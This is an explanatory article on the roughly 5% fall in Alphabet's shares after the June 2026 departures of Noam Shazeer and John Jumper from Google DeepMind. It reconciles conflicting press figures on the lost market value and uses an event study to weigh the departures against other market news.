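# The fall in Alphabet's shares after Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left Google in June 2026

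## What happened to Alphabet's shares after Noam Shazeer and John Jumper left?

Shares in Alphabet, the company that owns Google, closed about 5% lower on Monday 22 June 2026, their worst day in more than a year. The previous week, two of the best-known researchers at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had announced that they were leaving for competitors. Noam Shazeer was joining OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and John Jumper was joining Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most press accounts attributed the fall to the two resignations.

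Google DeepMind builds Gemini, the family of general-purpose AI models behind Google's chatbot app and the AI tools Google sells to businesses. Alphabet was spending heavily as it invested in this work. *Jim Cramer Calls Noam Shazeer's Jump to OpenAI a 'Coup'* (Ehsan, 2026) put its capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and AI chips) at $35.67 billion for the first quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. The Gemini app had passed 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025. Alphabet's stock market value had climbed above $4 trillion, which *Alphabet's stock plummeted following the announcement that a Nobel laureate was leaving* (Oninvest, 2026) attributed to hopes that the company would lead in AI.

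### The two researchers

Shazeer first joined Google in 2000, where his early projects included the search engine's spell checker, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. In 2017 he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, a neural network design in which the model weighs how much each word of a passage bears on the others. Gemini and OpenAI's GPT models both use this design. He later helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot system. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts to stay at*, reports that Shazeer left in frustration in 2021 because Google was slow to turn LaMDA into a product. He and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI, a start-up whose users chat with AI versions of celebrities, fictional characters and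 characters they invent.

Google brought Shazeer and his Character.AI co-founder back in August 2024, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Part of the start-up's research team came with them, but Google did not buy Character.AI, which remained a separate legal entity. The money secured a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, and the agreement also required Shazeer to return to Google, according to Quartz (2026), which drew on Reuters. Press reports often oversimplify by treating the whole sum as the price of Shazeer. It is unclear how much Google would have paid for him alone, though Kahn reports that he made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal.

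After returning to Google, Shazeer became a vice president of engineering and led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. At OpenAI, he was to lead research on model architecture, the basic design of a neural network, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*.

Jumper made his reputation in science. During nearly nine years at DeepMind, he led the work on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence, a problem biochemists had worked on for about fifty years. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and it earned Jumper and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. After the prize, Jumper worked on models of how proteins bind to one another and to the small molecules often used as drugs. He had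 also become interested in large language models as tools for scientists, and Kahn connects his hiring with Anthropic's stated plan to do more in biology. Jumper was a vice president but not one of Gemini's leaders, so his resignation affected the product investors were watching less directly than Shazeer's did.

### The announcements

News outlets give three different dates for Shazeer's announcement. *Alphabet Loses $270 Bn After Google AI Departures* (Outlook Business) dates it to 16 June, *Alphabet shares tumble 5% as Google loses two key AI researchers* (Kim, 2026) to 17 June, and both Oninvest and Kahn to Thursday 18 June. A difference of one day changes which trading session first reflected the news.

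Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI in a post on X. Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026), datelined 17 June, reports that he spoke on Wednesday, which was the 17th, and 9to5Google's *Gemini's co-lead is leaving Google to join OpenAI* says he posted "this evening". The copy of the post embedded in Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Noam Shazeer to join company after leaving Google* (2026) is dated 18 June. Time zones can account for the difference, because New York is four hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) in summer, so a post made there late on Wednesday evening is dated Thursday in UTC.

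The pseudonymous X user Lisan al Gaib (2026), in *Noam Shazeer*, was already discussing the move at 8:41 pm New York time on the Wednesday, judging by the post's identifying number, which encodes when it was posted. If the date on Shazeer's own post follows UTC, he published it between 8 pm and 8:41 pm. The main session on the Nasdaq exchange, where Alphabet's shares trade, ends at 4 pm, and after-hours trading ends at 8 pm, according to Twelve Data's *Historical data*. Wednesday's closing price therefore does not reflect the announcement. Investors on the exchange could first act on it at 4 am on Thursday 18 June, when early trading starts.

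In the post, Shazeer called the move a difficult decision and said he was proud of the team at Google, but he gave no reason for leaving. Google said in a statement, "We are grateful for Noam's meaningful contributions to Google over the years," according to RTTNews' *Gemini AI Project Co-Lead Noam Shazeer Leaves Google To Join OpenAI*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since the company's earliest days and that it "only took 10 years".

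Jumper then announced his departure on Friday 19 June, also on X. He wrote that he was grateful for his years at DeepMind and would join Anthropic "after taking some time to recharge". CNBC's *Alphabet paces for worst day in a year after AI talent exits* and most other outlets give the Friday date, but Stocktwits' *Did Google's AI Ambitions Take A Hit Twice In A Week?* places the announcement "over the weekend". Alphabet thanked him for his work advancing science and AI in a statement to the financial weekly Barron's, and Anthropic confirmed the hire, as Quartz reported. By the following Tuesday neither researcher had publicly explained his decision, according to Kahn.

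That Friday, 19 June, was Juneteenth, a public holiday when American stock exchanges close. Nasdaq's *Historic Stock Lookup*, which lists prices for Nasdaq's own shares, has no entry for that week after Thursday the 18th. Outlook Business therefore cannot be right to date Alphabet's fall to the 19th. Investors had already had one full session to respond to Shazeer's news, but Jumper's circulated for a three-day weekend before anyone could trade on it in New York.

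### The share price from 17 to 26 June

A share's close is its last price in the day's main session, and newspapers report the daily change from one close to the next. The intraday low is the lowest price of the day, which may be well below the close. A company's market value, or market capitalisation, is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Alphabet has two classes of share on the exchange, Class A (ticker GOOGL), which carries a vote, and Class C (GOOG), which does not. Their prices move closely together but not identically. The prices below are for Class A.

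Alphabet's shares were already well below their peak when Shazeer announced his departure. Their record close was $402.62, on 13 May, and their highest intraday price was $408.61, in the week of 18 May, according to Barchart. By 12 June they had fallen to $359.68. On Wednesday 17 June, some hours before the announcement, they closed at about $363.77, nearly 10% below the record close. The decline followed a steep climb, and Ehsan calculated that the shares had still more than doubled over the twelve months to 18 June.

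| Date (2026) | News | Alphabet Class A shares |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 17 June | Shazeer announces his move in the evening, after trading has ended | Closed at about $363.77 |
| Thursday 18 June | First session after Shazeer's announcement | Closed at $368.03, up 1.17% |
| Friday 19 June | Jumper announces his move | No trading (public holiday) |
| Monday 22 June | First session after Jumper's announcement | Low of $341.72, down 7.1%; closed at $349.68, down 4.99% |
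| Tuesday 23 to Friday 26 June | Alphabet's entry to the Dow Jones index announced; reports of further resignations | Ended the week near $338, about 3.5% below Monday's close |

The first resignation, Shazeer's, produced no visible fall in Alphabet's shares by Thursday's close. They slipped 0.42% before the market opened, then rose with the wider market and finished the day higher than they had started. That morning Jim Cramer, a television stock market commentator, called Shazeer's move a "coup" for OpenAI and thought it strange that Alphabet's shares were barely falling.

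On Monday, the shares were down about 6% by midday. Quartz quoted a price of roughly $346.30 during the session, 5.9% below Thursday's close. The shares fell as low as $341.72, down $26.31, according to prices from StatMuse, but regained about $8 by 4 pm. Headlines reporting a 7% plunge refer to the day's low, while those reporting a 5% drop refer to the close. Kim gives the closing fall as 5.08%, slightly more than the 4.99% calculated from Class A prices. Kim's figure may refer to the Class C shares, but Kim does not specify the class.

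Accounts also differ on how unusual the day was. CNBC called it the steepest slide since a decline of about 7% in May 2025, while Oninvest, citing Bloomberg, called it the sharpest one-day drop since February. They probably used different measures. CNBC compared closing prices, and Oninvest described a fall of more than 7% during trading. In February, the shares could have fallen sharply during the day and recovered much of the loss by the close. The description "worst day in over a year" is correct for closing prices.

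Other technology shares also did poorly that day, but CNBC found that Alphabet did worse than the Nasdaq index and the other very large technology companies. Estimates of the market value lost ranged from Kim's $225 billion to Outlook Business's $270 billion. Monday's fall of $18.35 was about a third of the total decline from the shares' May record, since they were already $34.59 below it at Thursday's close. They still ended Monday about 12% higher than at the start of the year.

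The selling did not end on Monday. On Tuesday 23 June, S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that Alphabet would join the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large American companies, the following Monday (*Alphabet Set to Join and Honeywell International to Remain in Dow Jones*, 2026). Funds that copy the index must buy the shares of any company that joins, and companies ordinarily welcome membership. But on Thursday 25 June, CNBC reported that more Google AI researchers planned to leave for rival laboratories. The shares gave up their gains after that report, according to Webull, and were lower again in early trading on Friday.

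Alphabet's shares closed at about $338 on Friday 26 June, judging by two reports from the next session, on 29 June. BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet debuts in Dow Jones Industrial Average as index tilts toward tech* (2026) reported them up 3.7% at $350.24, and Barchart's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Is Trading Up Today* reported them up 4.9% at $353.56 at another point that day, which puts the earlier close between $337 and $338. The shares had therefore lost about 8% since the last close before Jumper's announcement. Roughly three-fifths of that loss came on Monday 22 June and the rest over the next four sessions. On 29 June, the day Alphabet joined the Dow, the shares rose back to about their 22 June closing price.

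## How much market value was lost, and why do the reports disagree?

Alphabet lost about $224 billion of market value between the close on Thursday 18 June 2026 and the close on Monday 22 June. Press figures range from $225 billion to $270 billion, and most of the difference probably comes from when the loss was measured. The larger figures fit Monday's prices around midday, when the shares were down about 6%, but several outlets printed those figures beside the closing fall of 5%.

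### The published figures

The lowest figure, $225 billion, comes from Kim, whose article appeared at 7 am on Tuesday in Seoul, which was 6 pm on Monday in New York. The market had closed two hours earlier, so Kim could use the final price. Kim also cites Motley Fool, an investment website, which put the loss at roughly $250 billion. *Alphabet Shares Slide 6% After Top AI Researchers Depart for Anthropic, OpenAI* also gives the $250 billion figure, along with a closing fall of 4.99%.

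*Alphabet Shares Plunge 6%* puts the loss at more than $256 billion, while IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals* puts it at $264 billion. Enterprise DNA (2026), a company that sells data and AI training, gave a figure of $269 billion, and Outlook Business gave $270 billion. On the Tuesday, Curaçao Chronicle's *Alphabet Loses Billions in Market Value* gave a range of $225 billion to $270 billion.

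### The number of shares

Checking these figures requires the change in the share price and the number of shares. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the second quarter, a mandatory filing with the US securities regulator, lists 12,230 million shares on 30 June. Of these, 5,868 million were Class A, 835 million Class B and 5,527 million Class C. Class B shares do not trade on the exchange, but they are part of the company, so the calculation here values them like Class A.

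Alphabet's share count had risen shortly before the fall. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter lists 12,116 million shares on 22 April. In early June the company sold new shares to pay for data centres and computing power. Alphabet (2026) priced about 25.5 million shares of each traded class on 2 June, and the banks running the sale had an option to buy another 3.8 million of each. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) reports that they used it in full. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought a further $10 billion of shares, or about 28 million if it paid the same prices.

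Both transactions closed on 4 June. Together they bring the April share count to about 12.203 billion, and share awards to employees probably account for most of the remaining 27 million. The count on 22 June was therefore between roughly 12.20 and 12.23 billion. Using one end of that range instead of the other changes the closing loss by only half a billion dollars.

### The loss at different times of day

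Alphabet's 12.23 billion shares were worth about $4.5 trillion at Thursday's close of $368.03, so each 1% fall in the price removed about $45 billion. The estimated loss therefore depends heavily on when the price is measured.

| Monday 22 June | Class A price | Fall since Thursday's close | Loss of market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day's low | $341.72 | 7.1% | $322 billion |
| Noon | About $346 | 6.0% | $269 billion |
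| Price quoted during the session | $346.30 | 5.9% | $266 billion |
| Afternoon | About $347.80 | 5.5% | $248 billion |
| Close | $349.68 | 5.0% | $224 billion |

Moadel (2026) gives the noon price in *Alphabet Sinks 6%, Amazon Slides 4% Amid AI Capex Anxiety*, and Quartz gives the $346.30 figure. StockStory's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) Shares Are Getting Obliterated Today* (2026) reports the afternoon fall of 5.5% and shows the price back at $349.71 by 3:50 pm, ten minutes before the close.

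Kim's figure of $225 billion is consistent with the closing price. The small difference may come from the Class C shares, which cost about 1% less than Class A in the June sale. If that was still true on 18 June, and if the 5.08% fall in Kim's report refers to Class C, the total loss comes to $225.3 billion.

The $269 billion and $270 billion figures fit the noon price of $346.30 almost exactly. The $264 billion figure also fits that price if it was calculated with the April count of 12,116 million shares, which gives a loss of $263 billion. IBTimes UK and Enterprise DNA may therefore be describing nearly the same moment with different share counts. The $250 billion figure could be the afternoon loss or just a round number.

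| Published loss | Source | Fall reported with it | Fall needed to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $225 billion | Kim | 5.08% | 5.0% |
| $250 billion | *Alphabet Shares Slide 6% After Top AI Researchers Depart for Anthropic, OpenAI* | 4.99% | 5.6% |
| $256 billion | *Alphabet Shares Plunge 6%* | 6% | 5.7% |
| $264 billion | IBTimes UK | About 5% | 5.9% |
| $269 billion | Enterprise DNA | About 11%, from the May peak | 6.0% |
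| $270 billion | Outlook Business | Nearly 5% | 6.0% |

IBTimes UK reported that the shares closed down around 5%, "erasing approximately $264 billion". The two figures cannot both be correct for the close. A fall of $18.35 a share would have erased $264 billion only if Alphabet had 14.4 billion shares, over two billion more than it actually had. The most likely explanation is that someone calculated the dollar figure during the day, and later versions of the story updated only the percentage.

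InvestingCube's *Alphabet Stock Is Flashing Red. But Is the “Brain Drain” Sentiment Justified?* (2026) makes the opposite mistake. It combines a fall of approximately 7%, which the shares reached only during trading, with the $225 billion loss at the close. A 7% fall would have meant a loss of about $315 billion.

### Which days the loss covers

The $270 billion in Outlook Business belongs to Monday the 22nd, not to the holiday on the 19th.

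Enterprise DNA makes a larger error by reporting a one-day loss of $269 billion, measured around noon, as the loss over "under five weeks". It gives a peak share price of $408.61 in May and a price of $361.99 on the morning of 22 June. That fall amounts to about $570 billion, more than double the reported loss.

The size of the loss depends on the period measured, and there are reasonable grounds for choosing a longer or shorter one. Alphabet lost about $172 billion between the close on Wednesday 17 June, the last before either resignation became public, and Monday's close. That is less than Monday's loss alone because the shares rose on the Thursday. Measured to Friday 26 June, when the shares closed at about $338, the loss was roughly $315 billion, but by then investors had also heard that other researchers were leaving.

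### What a loss of market value means

Market value applies the price of the latest trade to every share in existence, including the great majority that did not change hands on 22 June. The fall that day took no cash out of Alphabet. According to StatMuse, 540 million Class A shares traded in June up to and including the 22nd, an average of 36 million a session, or about 0.6% of the class. An investor's 100 shares were worth $36,803 on Thursday evening and $34,968 on Monday evening, but the investor lost cash only by selling.

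Alphabet held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities on 30 June, nearly twice as much as at the end of 2025. It had already received the money from its June share sale, so the later fall in its share price did not reduce the proceeds.

A lower share price can still hurt a company that plans to sell more shares. Alphabet had announced a programme to sell up to $40 billion of shares gradually, and did not expect to begin before the third quarter. Raising the full amount would take about 109 million shares at $368.03 and 114 million at $349.68, so selling at the lower price would leave existing shareholders with a slightly smaller part of the company.

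### Why a small change in expectations can move the price by 5%

In principle, a share is worth the cash that the company will produce for its owners in the future, with distant cash counting for less than cash next year. If the cash grows at a constant rate for ever, a simple formula gives the value:

**Value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)**

The discount rate is the yearly return investors require for waiting and taking risks. It must be higher than the growth rate for the formula to work.

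Suppose investors expect $4 of cash per share next year, growing by 5% a year, and require a return of 9%. The share is worth $4 / (0.09 − 0.05) = $100. If they come to expect 5% less cash in every future year, next year's figure drops to $3.80 and the share's value to $95. The value also drops to $95 if the required return rises from 9% to 9.21%, or if expected growth falls from 5% to 4.79%, with the other figures unchanged.

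The share price can therefore fall 5% without investors expecting the company to earn 5% less next year. They may have become slightly less confident about growth far in the future, or they may want a slightly higher return because the business looks riskier or interest rates have risen. The price alone does not show which of these explanations is correct.

The effect is stronger when the gap between the two rates is small. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was $73.3 billion in 2025, according to Enterprise DNA, or 1.6% of its market value on 18 June. If the gap in the formula is 1.6%, raising the discount rate by less than 0.1 percentage points lowers the value by 5%.

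The formula assumes steady growth, which does not describe Alphabet well, so the result should not be taken as a serious valuation. Analysts expected the company's free cash flow to drop to about $20.5 billion in 2026, according to Enterprise DNA, because it was spending so much on data centres and chips. Investors were paying for cash they hoped to see years later. The formula does show why the price of such a company is so sensitive to opinions about the distant future.

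Professional estimates of a company's value can also stay the same when its share price changes. Morningstar's *Alphabet* kept its fair value estimate at $433 a share after the two resignations, and Monday's close was 19% below that estimate.

### Comparison with May 2025

Alphabet's shares had last closed down by more on 7 May 2025, when they fell about 7%. That day Eddy Cue, the Apple executive in charge of services, testified in the American government's antitrust case over Google's dominance of internet search. He said that searches in Safari, Apple's web browser, had declined for the first time, and that Apple was considering adding AI search services to it. Google was paying Apple billions of dollars a year to be Safari's default search engine, so the testimony concerned Google's most profitable business. Google replied that total searches were still growing, including those from Apple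 devices.

The Class A shares fell from about $163 to about $151 that day. With roughly 12.1 billion shares outstanding, Alphabet lost around $145 billion in market value. The fall in June 2026 was smaller as a percentage (5% compared with 7%) but about 50% larger in dollars. The share price had more than doubled in between, so each 1% was worth $45 billion instead of $20 billion.

The losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars partly because the company had become so large. Kim called the $225 billion loss the biggest one-day loss in Alphabet's history, which may well have been correct in dollars at the time, although the shares had fallen by larger percentages before. Later falls soon exceeded both the dollar figure and the "worst day in over a year". The shares fell more than 7% in one day in July (Fortune, 2026). On 29 October they fell 13% (The National, *Tech stocks slide as Alphabet’s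 record plunge revives AI fears*, 2026), and Quasim (2026), in *Alphabet loses nearly $500 billion in market value*, put that day's loss at more than twice the June figure.

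## How much of the fall can be put down to the departures?

Fortune (2026) reported that news of the two departures sent Google's shares down more than 5% on Monday 22 June, and mentioned no other cause. But Amazon's shares fell 4.75% that day and Microsoft's fell 3.18%, though neither company was in the news for losing a famous researcher. Investors had several other reasons to sell Alphabet that day, and any estimate of the departures' effect has to allow for them.

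### Other news that day

Interest rates had worried investors since Wednesday 17 June, when the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) held its first rate-setting meeting under a new chair, Kevin Warsh. The Fed left its rate at 3.50% to 3.75%, but Warsh stressed the need to bring inflation down. The next day traders saw a roughly 50% chance of a quarter-point rise as soon as September, according to the Miami Herald's *Wall St indexes advance with boost from chips, Iran optimism* (2026). Dolan's *Morning Bid* (2026) reported that by Tuesday 23 June they were treating a September rise as all but certain. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose 0.06 percentage points on Monday 22 June, to 4.51%.

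Higher rates raise the return that investors require from shares and make borrowing more expensive. *Markets tumble worldwide as Fed resets expectations* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Barclays estimate that the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, would issue $200 billion of new debt in 2026. Taken literally, the simple valuation formula used earlier implies that Monday's rise in bond yields would lower Alphabet's share price by more than 3%.

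The rest of the market suggests that fear of higher interest rates had a much smaller effect. Real estate shares are especially sensitive to rates, and they lost 2.5% on the day of the Fed meeting, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026). Briefing.com's *Mega-cap weakness outweighs semiconductor momentum and rotational buying* (2026) reported that on Monday 22 June they gained 1.4%, more than any other sector of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and that the shares of smaller companies rose too. If fear of higher rates had driven Monday's selling, real estate shares should have been among the first to fall.

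Shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, fell 16.43% on Monday 22 June, from $185.00 to $154.60, ten days after its IPO. The company was preparing to raise at least $20 billion by selling bonds, according to Axios (2026). Alphabet had invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015 and held 551.2 million of its shares at the end of June 2026, CTV News reported. The fall of $30.40 a share therefore cut the value of Alphabet's stake by $16.8 billion, or 0.37% of Alphabet's own market value. This assumes Alphabet held the same number of shares on 22 June, which is likely because most early investors cannot sell immediately after an IPO.

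Reports often overstate Alphabet's stake in SpaceX. Chauhan (2026), in *Nasdaq 100 set to shed over $1 trillion as tech selloff deepens*, valued SpaceX at $1.95 trillion when its shares cost $149.10, which implies about 13.1 billion shares and a stake of 4.2%. Tolomia (2026), writing for Quartz, puts the stake at roughly 6%. The difference matters little here, because even 5% of the $400 billion that SpaceX lost would have been $20 billion, less than a tenth of Alphabet's loss.

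Worry about AI spending was probably more important, though it is harder to measure. Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, according to Ehsan, and had just sold about $85 billion of new shares to help pay for it. Its Class C shares fell 3.81% when it announced the sale on 2 June, while the S&P 500 rose slightly, according to Briefing.com's *AI infrastructure trade fuels another record push* (2026). Briefing.com's *Magnificent seven stocks mostly higher* (2026) reported that the shares were up about 2.5% by late morning two days later, and they had by then recovered much of the loss.

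Neither the spending plan nor the share sale was new on 22 June, so the price already reflected them. Worry about them could still have grown, because SpaceX's bond sale was a fresh reminder of how much money the AI industry needed. At about 1:20 pm that day, Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) quoted David Wagner, a portfolio manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, as saying that Alphabet's fall was "more of a broader sector pullback" caused by anxiety over AI spending. Wagner distinguished the companies spending the money from those receiving it. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were then together on course to lose more than $248 billion, nearly as much as Alphabet.

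Closing prices mostly support Wagner. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which were all spending heavily on data centres, fell by between 2% and 5%. Micron, which sells them memory chips, rose 6.82%, and Super Micro Computer, which sells servers, rose 15.66%. But Broadcom, which also makes chips, fell 4.7%, according to *US Stocks Close Mixed Pressured by Megacaps* (Couto, 2026), and Netflix, which has little to do with data-centre spending, fell 5.82%.

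Newspapers were also reporting a Wall Street Journal interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella argued that AI should become a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price, according to Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset; Warns against OpenAI-Anthropic dominance* (2026). If that happened, Alphabet would find it harder to earn back what it was spending on Gemini. There is no reliable figure for the interview's effect on the shares, and Reuters' report on that day's close does not mention it. An investor persuaded by Nadella would have had less reason to worry about losing Shazeer, because researchers who can build better models are worth less if customers choose mainly on price.

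A California court also refused Google and YouTube a new trial after a jury found that their platforms were designed to be addictive for young users. StockStory listed this ruling among the causes of the fall because it exposed Alphabet to damages and similar lawsuits. The verdict was already public, so the only news was that Google had failed to overturn it at this stage. The ruling's effect on the shares was probably small, but comparing them with Amazon's or Microsoft's cannot separate it from the effect of the departures.

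Finally, investors expected OpenAI and Anthropic to hold IPOs. Until then, investors who wanted a stake in a leading AI laboratory could buy Alphabet's shares on an exchange, but not those of its two closest rivals. Fund managers who planned to buy the new shares would need cash, and could raise it by selling Alphabet. SpaceX's IPO had just taken $86 billion from investors. But Reuters was already calling OpenAI "IPO-bound" when it reported Shazeer's move on 17 June, so the expected IPOs do not explain why investors would sell on the following Monday in particular.

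### How an event study works

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share. The idea is to work out what the share would have done that day without the news, and then to subtract this from what it actually did. The difference is the abnormal return:

**Abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

A daily return is the percentage change in price from one close to the next. The researcher first collects daily returns for the share and for a market index over a period before the event, often several months or a year, and fits a straight line to them. The slope of the line, β (beta), measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market. With a β of 1.2, the share tends to fall 1.2% when the market falls 1%. The intercept, α (alpha), is the share's average daily return when the market does not move.

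The researcher then puts the market's return on the day of the event into the formula to predict the share's return. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this prediction. The news probably mattered if the abnormal return is much larger than the share's usual daily deviations from the line, but if it is about the same size, the fall may just be ordinary daily variation.

Google Finance listed a β of 1.22 for Alphabet in September 2026. Published betas usually compare a share with the S&P 500, which fell 0.37% on 22 June. For a single day α is close to zero. Alphabet's shares had more than doubled in the previous year, but even that amounts to only about 0.3% a day, and part of it came from the rising market. With α set to zero, the calculation is:

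**−4.99% − (1.22 × −0.37%) = −4.54%**

On this measure, the market accounts for less than half a percentage point of Alphabet's fall. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell 1.32%, so using it instead, with a β of 1, shrinks the abnormal return to −3.67 percentage points.

The Composite may not be a good guide to technology shares that day, because SpaceX pulled it down. Couto reported that the Nasdaq 100, which covers the exchange's largest companies and did not yet include SpaceX, lost only 0.2%. Each index also includes Alphabet, so a little of the market fall used in the calculation was Alphabet's own.

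### Comparison with other technology companies

A more serious weakness of both calculations is that they assume Alphabet would have followed the whole market without the resignations, but investors were selling a particular group of companies on 22 June. Many event studies compare a company's shares with those of similar companies instead. The table gives closing prices before Shazeer's announcement (17 June), after it (18 June) and after Jumper's (22 June). The prices for the other companies come mainly from Briefing.com. Apple's change on 22 June comes from Korea Economic Daily's *Nasdaq Falls 1.3% as Alphabet, Amazon Slide; Dow Rises*, and the index closes for 18 June come from the Associated Press's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 6/18/2026* (2026).

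| | Close, 17 June | Close, 18 June | Close, 22 June | Change on 18 June | Change on 22 June | Change over both sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Class A) | $363.77 | $368.03 | $349.68 | +1.17% | −4.99% | −3.87% |
| Amazon | $237.50 | $244.39 | $232.79 | +2.90% | −4.75% | −1.98% |
| Microsoft | $378.91 | $379.40 | $367.34 | +0.13% | −3.18% | −3.05% |
| Meta | $567.58 | $577.22 | $563.85 | +1.70% | −2.32% | −0.66% |
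| Nvidia | $204.65 | $210.69 | $208.66 | +2.95% | −0.96% | +1.96% |
| Apple | $295.95 | $298.01 | About $297 | +0.70% | −0.34% | +0.35% |
| Nasdaq Composite | 26,021.65 | 26,517.93 | 26,166.60 | +1.91% | −1.32% | +0.56% |
| S&P 500 | 7,420.10 | 7,500.58 | 7,472.79 | +1.08% | −0.37% | +0.71% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are the closest matches to Alphabet, since investors were worried about AI spending and all three were spending on a similar scale. Nvidia, by contrast, receives much of that money. The next table shows how much the answer changes depending on what Alphabet is compared with. Its fourth column also removes the 0.37 points that Alphabet lost on its SpaceX shares.

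| Alphabet compared with | Expected return on 22 June | Abnormal return | Without the SpaceX stake | Loss of market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (β = 1.22) | −0.45% | −4.54% | −4.17% | $188 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite (β = 1) | −1.32% | −3.67% | −3.30% | $149 billion |
| Average of all five companies | −2.31% | −2.68% | −2.31% | $104 billion |
| Average of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | −3.42% | −1.57% | −1.20% | $54 billion |
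| Amazon alone | −4.75% | −0.24% | +0.13% | None |

The estimate therefore runs from nothing to $188 billion. (The figure for the Nasdaq Composite is slightly too low, because subtracting the index's return already removes some of the effect of SpaceX.)

Amazon fell almost as much as Alphabet on Monday, but a single company is a poor standard for comparison because it may have had news of its own. Amazon had risen 2.90% on 18 June after Bloomberg reported that it might sell its AI chips to other companies' data centres, and some of Monday's fall may have been a reversal of that gain. Over the two sessions together, Alphabet lost almost two percentage points more than Amazon.

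The timing on Monday also suggests that something specific to Alphabet was pushing its shares down. By 10:30 am, an hour after the market opened, its Class C shares were already down 5.43%, while Amazon was down 3.76% and the Nasdaq Composite less than 1%, according to Briefing.com's *Mega-cap weakness weighing on major averages* (2026). An early drop like this would be expected if investors had read about Jumper over the long weekend and sold as soon as they could. Alphabet recovered a little by the close while Amazon kept falling, so the two ended the day with similar losses.

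The comparison with similar companies could understate the effect of the departures if Alphabet's bad news also lowered the other companies' shares. Bill Northey of US Bank told Reuters that the group "tends to trade together", and *Reuters' S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech (2026)* reported declines across the group. Some investors hold these companies through funds that buy and sell them together. Korea Economic Daily also listed worry over the loss of AI talent as one reason technology shares in general were weak. However, it is not obvious why Google's loss should be bad for Amazon and Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, the two laboratories that had just hired Google's researchers.

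### Alphabet's normal daily variation

Share prices move every day, often for no clear reason, so the abnormal return has to be compared with the shares' usual daily moves. Closing prices from StatMuse for the first half of February 2026 and from Stock Alarm for the first half of April cover 19 sessions, in which Alphabet's Class A shares moved by an average of 1.5% a day, up or down. The standard deviation, a measure of spread that gives extra weight to large moves, was about 1.9%. A fall of 4.99% was therefore unusual. StockStory counted only four moves of more than 5% in the previous year.

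The abnormal return varies less than the share price because the calculation removes the market's contribution. If the market accounts for about a third of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), abnormal returns have a standard deviation of about 1.5%. Researchers usually want a result about two standard deviations from zero, here roughly 3 points, before they rule out chance. Alphabet's gap to the S&P 500 is well above that threshold, and its gap to the Nasdaq Composite is also above it. The gap to the average of the five companies, 2.68 points, is just below it.

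Alphabet's 1.57-point gap with Amazon, Microsoft and Meta is well within the normal range. There were larger gaps among those three companies the previous week. On 17 June Meta fell 5.44%, about 1.8 points more than the average of Amazon and Microsoft, and the next day Amazon did 2.8 points better than Microsoft. Gaps of that size can occur without a prominent resignation. The normal range is a rough estimate, since 19 sessions is a small sample and April was an unusually good month for Alphabet's shares, but a longer record probably wouldn't make a 1.57-point gap look exceptional.

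### Why did the shares rise after Shazeer's announcement?

Shazeer's resignation should have mattered more to investors than Jumper's, yet Alphabet's shares rose 1.17% on Thursday 18 June.

That rise does not rule out an effect from the news, because nearly all stocks rose that day. The United States and Iran had signed an interim agreement to extend their ceasefire and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which lowered oil prices and eased investors' worries about inflation. Chip stocks rose after President Trump said Intel would make chips for Apple. The Nasdaq 100 gained 2.48%, according to Barchart's *Stocks Sharply Higher as US-Iran Peace Deal Eases Inflation Risks* (2026).

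The same event-study calculation gives Alphabet a slightly negative abnormal return for the Thursday. Its shares did 0.15 percentage points worse than their β and the S&P 500 predict, 0.41 points worse than the average of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 0.74 points worse than the Nasdaq Composite. Shazeer's departure may therefore have lowered Alphabet's market value by about half a percent, or a little over $20 billion. Deviations of that size happen on most days, so the true effect could equally be zero.

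This makes it difficult to attribute all of Monday's fall to the resignations. If losing a leader of Gemini lowered the shares by half a point at most, it is hard to see why losing a scientist who worked mainly on proteins would lower them by 4 or 5. There are two reasonable replies to this argument.

One possible explanation is that Jumper's resignation made Shazeer's look like part of a pattern. A single researcher may leave for personal reasons, but two resignations in three days suggest that something is wrong at the laboratory. Suppose investors thought there was a 1% chance that Google DeepMind had a serious problem keeping its best people, and that a famous researcher was five times as likely to resign in a given week if it did. The first resignation would raise that chance to about 5%, and the second would raise it to about 20%. The second rise is about four times as large in percentage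 points, even though the two resignations are equally informative.

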